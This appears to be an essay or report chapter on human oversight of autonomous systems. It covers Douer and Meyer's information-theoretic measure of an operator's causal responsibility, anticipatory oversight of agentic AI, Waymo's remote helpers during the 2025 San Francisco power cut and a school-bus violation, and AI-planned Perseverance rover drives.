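Another approach is to ask the operator only questions that need little background. In *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021) describe their team's entry in a DARPA contest to explore tunnels, urban underground sites and caves. One operator directed a fleet of robots, which often lost contact, and had an hour to find objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. The robots combined their measurements into a shared map and could divide the exploration among themselves. The operator confirmed what they had found, told them which regions mattered most, and decided when to launch a drone from a ground robot.

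These decisions need very different amounts of knowledge. An operator can recognise a backpack from one picture, even if she has not been following the robot for the past half hour. To decide when to launch the drone, she needs to know the terrain, what the other robots have already explored and whether the ground robot could reach the area itself. The shared map gives her much of this, but she has to spend time reading it.

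Hudson and colleagues also report that the operator set waypoints by hand in the first event. In the second, the robots could explore alone, but operators tended to prefer waypoints because the team had tested them for longer. By the third, autonomous exploration accounted for most of the distance covered and objects found. The robots and sites also changed between events, so the comparison does not show how much the operators' awareness suffered or whether that mattered.

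Narrow questions work well when the robot has recognised what it does not know, but they help less with mistakes it has not noticed. An operator may correctly confirm from a close-up that an object is a backpack, but she cannot tell from the picture that the robot passed a side tunnel on the way and wrongly marked it as a dead end.

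## Whether the final say is control when the robot supplies the information

An operator who confirms a find from the robot's own photograph has the final say, but she knows only what the robot has sent her. Many policies treat such approval as human control. Critics answer with an example that Horowitz and Scharre gave in the debate on autonomous weapons. A weapon fires only when a person in an isolated room authorises it by pressing a button, and he presses the button whenever a light comes on, with no other information to go on.

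Most operators know more than that. They have experience and may have other sources, and they can refuse. So the disagreement is about how much a particular operator adds. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate this.

### Measuring the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to what happens. It can differ a lot from her official duties or legal liability.

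The measure uses entropy, a number for how uncertain an outcome is. Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions someone would have to ask to learn the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values *z* have probabilities *p*(*z*), the formula is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

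The human share is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the action that is finally carried out. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's sensor readings, *Y*ₐ is what it infers from them, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The top line is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains when all the *Y* values are known. In the model, only the human can cause this uncertainty. A share of 0 means that the machine's data fully determine the final action, and a share of 1 means that they don't help to predict it.

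Suppose a robot advises opening a valve half the time and closing it half the time, and its operator follows either advice in 90% of cases. Without the advice, the two outcomes are equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is 1. With the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

so her share is about 0.47. If she follows the advice 99% of the time, it falls to about 0.08.

An operator can have a high share without knowing anything. One who ignored the robot and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, and one who always did the opposite of its advice would have a share of 0. Douer and Meyer therefore also calculate the share a rational operator would have if she knew how accurate the machine was and weighed its advice correctly.

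### A weapon that needs a human decision

The main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator sees the classification, observes a different property of the object herself, and decides whether to attack. Either the system or the operator might use the object's appearance, while the other uses its electromagnetic signals. In the calculation, 20% of the objects are targets.

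Each party has a sensitivity, which expresses how well its observations separate targets from everything else. An observer who makes both kinds of error equally often is right 69% of the time with a sensitivity of 1, and 87% of the time with a sensitivity of 2.3. The human share depends mainly on the ratio between the two sensitivities:

| Machine's sensitivity compared with the human's | Human share |
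|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Under 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The human has the final say in every row. In the last row, a rational operator would nearly always do what the robot suggests, because her own observation is too poor to justify overriding it.

Her share rises again if her priorities differ from the designers', because she then has good reason to depart from the machine's advice, even when the machine is more sensitive than she is. The designers may worry most about missing a target, for example, while she worries most about hitting a civilian. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, a large difference of this kind raises her share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

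In Douer and Meyer's model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she objects, since she has the same information either way. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, consider the difference fundamental. They compare approval to a gate that the process must pass through, and a veto to a switch on a process that otherwise runs by itself. Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time, so it does not cover what happens when the operator does not respond.

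### What people do with an alert system

Operators may not weigh advice correctly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the share of responsibility people should take, as calculated from a model, with the share they took and the share they felt they had.

Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, though the lengths of the two groups overlapped. An automatic aid classified each item with a red or green light. The students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

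For half of the students the groups overlapped a lot, which made them weak inspectors with a sensitivity of 1. The others were strong inspectors with a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone made 100 decisions with a weak aid and 100 with a strong one, which had the same two sensitivities. Afterwards they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Inspector | Aid | Recommended share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
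|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The weak inspectors with a strong aid were furthest from the recommendation. They trusted their own eyes too much, and their combined sensitivity was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Strong inspectors with a strong aid reached 2.6, higher than either was designed to achieve alone.

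A second experiment gave two strong aids to 30 students who were weak inspectors. With the aid that had the same priorities as they did, the students took a 43% share, while the model's recommended share was again 12%. The other aid was extremely cautious, catching 99.6% of the defective items but also flagging 65% of the good ones. With this aid, the students took an 85% share, while the model's recommended share was 73%.

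People overrated their ability when they were much worse than the machine, but across the six conditions, their sense of how much they had contributed closely followed their actual contribution. The statistical analysis suggests, however, that this sense came more from their opinion of the machine than from what they had contributed. An operator who wrongly thinks her robot is poor may therefore also misjudge her own contribution.

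Most of these students were studying engineering, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Someone who approves a robot's actions in a reactor building may not find out for weeks, if at all.

### Blame in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure at a dairy in Israel. When an alert indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 containers triggers the alert while there is still milk inside.

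The operators remember roughly when they last filled each container, and they estimated that they could tell whether one was empty 90% of the time. But the alert is right 99.975% of the time. Even when an alert comes and the operator believes there is still milk, the chance that he is right is only about 0.225%. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, so obeying a doubtful alert has an expected cost of

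0.00225 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels.

Climbing up to look inside delays production by 15 minutes, which costs 750 shekels and is nearly always wasted. The operator should therefore always obey, and his calculated share is zero.

Five employees judged an imagined case in which the operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought he bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the others largely agreed with the supervisor. In another case, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Three of the five held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal but suggest that people generally hold others more responsible than themselves. However, the final version of the student experiments found no such difference once both ratings were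 on a common scale.

The supervisor had a point about the ruined milk. In the story, he had filled that container half an hour before the alert, and a container normally lasts four hours, so he could have told the operator that the alert was almost certainly false. An analyst who leaves out a source of knowledge can make an operator look more helpless than he has to be. Here, the calculation gives the operator a share of zero because it includes only the operator's own memory and a demanding climb. With an easy way to ask the supervisor, or a display of when each container was last filled, the best decision would have been different.

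### Are "human in the loop" policies misleading?

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and futile. Their calculations support this when the operator observes much less well than the machine and shares its priorities. One of their examples is Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company can appear to comply by adding an employee who relies almost entirely on the software.

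Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion without any mathematics. A person who has to click "approve" is necessary for the decision, but she oversees the system only if she is prepared for the task and able to intervene effectively. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that a human in the loop stops being a safeguard once people treat the AI's suggestion as beyond challenge. It still calls for a person in military uses, but one with training, support and knowledge of the field. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), decision aids can also weaken an operator's judgement while leaving her formal authority intact.

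A designer also cannot judge whether operators have control by whether they feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, overseers felt less responsible when they had a single option, but about as responsible with two options as with six. A designer could therefore make overseers feel they had chosen by including a hopeless option alongside the real one. *Don't blame me* warns against such pseudo-choices.

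### A rare veto

In the valve example, an operator who overrules her robot once in 1,000 decisions has a share of only about 0.01. Her share would be the same whether her veto prevented a broken cup or a death, because entropy depends on how often outcomes occur, not on how much they matter. A low average share is therefore a poor reason to remove her.

The average also cannot show what she contributed on a particular day. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer a separate measure for single events. It compares three estimates of how likely something is: one from the machine's information alone, one from the human's alone, and one that combines them. If *D* is the distance between two estimates, the human share of the information is

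*D*(combined, machine) / [*D*(combined, machine) + *D*(combined, human)].

In their example, an alarm sounds for a fault that is present in 20% of cases, and the alarm alone raises the probability of a fault to 72%. The operator is usually a less accurate observer than the machine, but here she has seen strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which by itself would put the probability at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The distance from this combined estimate is 0.58 to the alarm-only estimate and 0.16 to the operator-only estimate, so she supplied about 79% of the information.

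She dismisses the alarm, and there turns out to be a fault. Her decision was still reasonable, because with the payoffs in the example, dismissing the alarm was worth +7.6 on average and accepting it −8.4. An investigator who knew only that she had overruled a better detector would probably have blamed her.

### Control through limits set beforehand

An operator can also influence what a robot does by giving it rules before it starts. Suppose she forbids it to enter any room above a certain radiation level, and it obeys all day without contacting her. Because her rule is now part of the robot's program, the robot's data predict everything it does. Her calculated share is therefore zero, and the measure attributes her decision to the robot.

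Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make the fullest case for this kind of control. Their example is a software assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. She gives the assistant rules and values to follow and specifies when it must refer a message to her. She later inspects what it did and revises the instructions. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having an assistant, and if she only reviewed overall patterns periodically, she would miss much of what matters to her. They argue that she remains answerable for the results even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

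This is a good answer to the claim that only the last decision counts, but the problem of information remains. When she inspects the assistant's work, she reads logs and justifications that the assistant produced. If it misread a message and recorded the misreading, the log will look fine. Baum and colleagues list failed inspections among the ways their scheme can go wrong. She would do better to read a few of the original messages or ask the people who sent them.

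### Stable and known conditions

The average measure assumes that the human, the machine and the mix of situations stay much the same over time. This assumption fails when the operator is learning or getting tired, or when the robot receives a software update. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals. They add that a rough estimate of the ratio between human and machine accuracy is often enough to place the share within a useful range. That may work for an alert system with years of records, but in a wrecked reactor nobody knows how often each situation will occur.

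Formal measures of responsibility, including those based on information theory, also need so much computation that they suit only simple cases with few actions and states, as George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. Their alternative, for people and robots moving in the same space, compares the collision-free movements open to one party with those it would have had if the other had moved as expected. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves her 20 safe movements instead of 80, the robot's score is (80 − 20) / 80 = 0.75. This measure can handle continuous movement, but it does not help with a distant operator who approves a plan, because it does not account for what either party knows.

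### An independent source of knowledge

Douer and Meyer's analysis implies that an operator has a significant share only if she brings something the machine lacks, such as her own source of information or better judgement about what to do. The benefit of a separate source is easy to calculate in their weapon model. If the human's and the machine's observations are independent and she combines them perfectly, their joint sensitivity is at most

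√(human² + machine²).

Two observers who each have a sensitivity of 2.3 could together reach 3.25, raising their accuracy from about 87% to about 95%. Pairing one of them with a weaker observer, with a sensitivity of 1, would raise accuracy only to about 90%. To get the full benefit, the operator also has to see how strong the machine's evidence is, since a plain red or green light discards part of it.

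A second screen showing the same camera picture adds little, because dirt on the lens would mislead both the operator and the robot. At the leaking pipe, a separate microphone, a pressure gauge that the robot does not use, or a telephone line to the maintenance crew would be better. The source also has to be cheap enough to use. In the dairy, a check that cost less than about 11 shekels would have been worth making whenever the operator doubted an alert.

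The weak inspectors made the results worse by raising their share from 12% to 46%, so a larger human share is not a goal in itself. A designer can instead compare the actual share with the one the model recommends. If operators take much more than recommended, they may need to see figures on how often they and the machine have been right. If they take much less, they may be approving the machine's decisions without checking them.

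An operator's judgement can also become less independent even if the equipment doesn't change. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has learned to assess danger in her patients the way the system does, and she relies on that way of assessing it even when she overrules the system. She can still examine the patient herself, but she may no longer look for signs that the system doesn't use. Baum and Laux suggest displays that show where an operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark, and a second overseer, outside the daily work, who reviews the pattern of decisions.

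## What driverless taxis and Mars rovers show

Driverless taxis and Mars rovers both get help from people who know the robot's surroundings only from pictures and measurements. A picture can reach a taxi's helper in a fraction of a second but takes many minutes to reach a rover's planners. The two cases therefore show how dividing decisions between people and robots works when information arrives quickly and when it arrives slowly.

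Most of the public evidence on taxis concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. By the company's calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or deaths. These figures suggest that the cars are good at making fast decisions about braking and steering. Most of their publicly documented failures involve misunderstanding what a scene means.

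### What the car asks a remote helper

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their self-driving vehicles from a distance. The published replies begin with Aurora's, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The day after Markey sent his letters, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed at a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote helpers work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

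A Waymo car does its own steering, braking and collision avoidance. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of helpers, and the software assigns it to a free helper trained for that type of question. The helper may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then returns to the pool. Nobody watches a particular car between questions. A separate, more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

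According to Waymo's letter, the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the helper does.

The helper mostly works from the car's own sensor data. TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* describes live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map built from the sensors. According to Zoox's letter, its helpers can also hear audio from the car's microphones and see the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send the helper a proposed plan to approve or replace. In most cases, the helper contributes a better interpretation of the scene rather than new facts about it.

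All seven companies state that the vehicle can refuse unsafe advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The companies differ more in what helpers may do and in how long a signal takes to travel one way. The table combines their letters with figures from Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies:

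| Company | What a remote helper may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve actions outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
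| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph off a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

At 30 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a lot to someone steering it remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When a helper only gives advice, their thinking time matters more than the signal delay. At 30 mph, a car would travel 67 metres while the helper spent five seconds on a question, so cars usually stop or slow down first.

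Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars. That would be about 43 cars per helper if the whole fleet were on the road, but the company does not disclose how many cars normally share a helper. All seven companies also refused to tell Markey how often helpers intervene. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote help in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share fell to about 6% as the cars got better at avoiding them. But without the total number of interventions, nobody outside the companies can work out how much the helpers contribute.

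### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sent a request to a human helper to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

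The two main accounts are a filing by Waymo (2026) to the state commission that regulates taxi services, and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Traffic lights start to fail, and the cars cope without notable problems, according to Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
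| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for another fire, and the city tells companies to keep their cars away |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get a car removed from a fire crew's route is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |

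Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. (Its account mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops.)

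City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

A calculation with invented figures shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose 400 cars share 35 helpers, who take 30 seconds to answer each question and so can answer 70 a minute. If each car asks a question every 20 minutes, the helpers receive only 20 a minute. In a power cut, each car might have a question after every two minutes of driving, which could produce 200 a minute. The helpers can still answer only 70, so each car gets an answer once every 400 / 70 = 5.7 minutes on average. It drives for two of those minutes and is stopped at a junction for the other 3.7.

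According to a post by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move them in a particular order. A helper who deals with one car at a time may not see that order.

Each car could detect that the light in front of it was off, but had no information that lights were off across the area. That information would have made a dark light much easier to interpret. The helper saw the junction through the same cameras, so could add little about it. Waymo could have told every car about the wider outage once instead of having helpers answer the same question repeatedly. It has since built a way to mark an area as blacked out and an alert for sudden rises in questions about dead traffic lights.

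The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the stoppages an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. His explanation fits the backlog, but the car at the substation was in the firefighters' way almost three hours before the requests surged. That car lacked the firefighters' knowledge of which road they needed.

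Telling the company did not always keep its cars out of the way either. The city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the area of the second fire, but at 5:43 a Waymo car was completely blocking a nearby street.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo cars in Austin had broken this rule at least 19 times that school year before the company issued a recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 cars.

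A month later, a remote helper contributed to another violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

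A driverless taxi sent a helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the helper answered. Nobody was hurt.

The car had enough information to stop but not to decide whether it had to stay stopped. The helper was supposed to supply the missing fact but got it wrong. The preliminary findings do not explain the error. Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. The helper was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff abroad was not the cause. A short delay in the picture is also unlikely to explain the error if the signals were already on when the car stopped for them.

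The incident shows a limit to letting the car reject advice. The car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer about something it could not work out itself.

It can still take its original suspicion into account. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus has active signals at 70%, and helpers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

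(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%.

That is about one in 22. Waiting does little harm and a mistake could kill a child, so the calculation of what an answer is worth favours staying put. A second "No" from another helper would reduce the chance to about 0.1% if the two helpers' errors were independent, but an unclear picture could mislead them both.

The division of decisions worked better in a collision in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil, who had minor injuries. A helper then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The car had to brake too quickly for anyone to be consulted, but the helper had time to advise on where it should wait for the police.

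### Road closures that the cars entered

A remote helper can answer only the questions that the car sends. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides nationwide and began gradually restoring them in late July.

According to a recall filing published by the NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also tried to identify planned closures beforehand, and enabled more remote help for cars that enter one anyway.

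Even after these changes, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame in November, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Another appeared to try to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways until it corrects the problem. Nusca reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

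The people who close a road know where the closure is, so a list of planned works could give the cars some of this knowledge before a trip. But the police may stop traffic without notice, and then the car has to recognise the situation itself, or at least recognise that it is unusual enough to ask about.

### Rules for remote help

When Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported on the companies' answers in March 2026, no federal standard governed remote assistance. The office announced that Markey was asking NHTSA to investigate and was preparing a bill to restrict the use of remote operators.

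States have gone further. California's DMV sets training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox's letter cites. California's AB 1777 covers how self-driving cars and their companies must respond at emergency scenes, including which areas the cars must avoid. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas introduced new regulations that require licensing and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

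San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans scaled to a company's fleet size, and exercises to test them. It also wants companies to tell cities how often, where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo opposes adding new safety rules in response to the power cut, arguing that it has already identified the necessary improvements. Cummings, who also developed the framework for automating skills before expertise, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the event shows why regulators should control how companies use remote operation.

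In 2023, the industry published its own best practices for remote assistance. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against them in 2025, checking training, daily operations and whether helpers only gave advice, and confirmed that Waymo complied. Waymo announced the result in November, a month before the power cut. A company can therefore meet the guidance and still have too few helpers available when hundreds of cars need them at once.

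### Decisions on Mars

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA JPL, the laboratory that operates NASA's Perseverance rover. A radio signal travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so it takes

225,000,000 / 300,000 = 750 seconds,

or 12.5 minutes, to get there. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a delay of about twenty minutes, which is possible because the distance varies a lot. Even at the average distance, a rover that asked about ten rocks in turn would spend more than four hours waiting for signals.

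People on Earth therefore choose the scientific goals and normally plan the route from images. They mark it with waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software examines the ground near the wheels and steers around hazards. Perseverance can process images and plan its path while moving.

This division follows what each party can see. Pictures from orbit show sand traps and boulder fields over long distances but miss small stones. The rover's cameras show nearby stones but not what is behind the next ridge.

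The rover handles most of the detailed driving. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma et al., 2023) reports that the rover's navigation software assessed 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it drove in its first Martian year. The rover can also choose some rocks to examine. Software called AEGIS searches its wide-angle pictures for targets that meet criteria scientists set beforehand, then points an instrument at them without waiting for the scientists to look at the pictures.

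### The drives that an AI model planned

In December 2025, engineers had an AI model plan Perseverance's route for the first time. NASA reports that the rover completed two such drives, on the 8th and 10th. They covered 210 and 246 metres, according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*.

The model, Anthropic's Claude, analysed images taken from orbit and data on the height and slope of the ground, according to ScienceAlert. It identified hazards such as sand traps, boulder fields and rocky outcrops, then set waypoints that avoided them. The rover's own navigation software drove the rover between these points.

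Before sending the route, engineers reviewed it and made minor edits. They also tested the commands on a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says the route was planned without input from human route planners, but people could still correct or reject it.

Claude planned routes using the same imagery and data as human planners, according to NASA JPL. The experiment therefore changed who interpreted the information but not where it was held. This supports the view that a machine can take over a decision from people once it interprets their information well enough. Two drives are too few to show how often Claude's routes would be unsafe.

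The digital twin can show that a command would tilt the rover too far on a known slope, but it cannot reveal a stone that is missing from both the images and the terrain model. The rover's cameras provide a separate check for such stones because they photograph the ground from close up.

### Quick answers, slow answers and many robots

The delays differ enormously. A signal to Mars takes about 5,000 times as long as a signal between a Waymo car and a helper in the United States. But the effects of a wait also depend on where the robot is standing:

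| | Driverless taxi | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot can know best | Where nearby vehicles and people are, and how they are moving | Which stones and slopes are near its wheels |
| What people can know best | What an unusual scene means, and what is happening elsewhere in the city | What is worth studying, and what the wider terrain looks like |
| One-way signal time | 0.15–0.25 seconds for Waymo | 12.5 minutes at the average distance |
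| What happens while it waits for an answer | It may block a road | It loses working time |

A rover that stops on firm ground is usually in a safe state, in Zilberstein's sense that it can still reach its goal when help comes late. A stopped taxi may be safe for its passengers but endanger someone else by blocking an ambulance. The rover can therefore wait for an answer over its slower link, while the taxi needs one quickly even though its helper is much closer.

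With a fast link, designers are also more likely to leave questions until they come up. One helper can serve many cars if they need help at different times, but a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing the same question answered at once, and cars that stop to wait can block fire engines. Perseverance has a whole team planning for it alone, so it does not compete with other rovers for an answer. If NASA had 800 rovers and a dust storm stopped them all, its planners would also have a backlog.

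Taxi companies can copy part of the Mars approach by sending the cars more information before they need it. This works well for planned roadworks and areas without power, because one message can serve the whole fleet. But a city changes faster than the surface of Mars, so some of that information will be out of date by the time a car arrives. When a police officer has just closed a street, a helper could phone the police to find out which way the cars should go.
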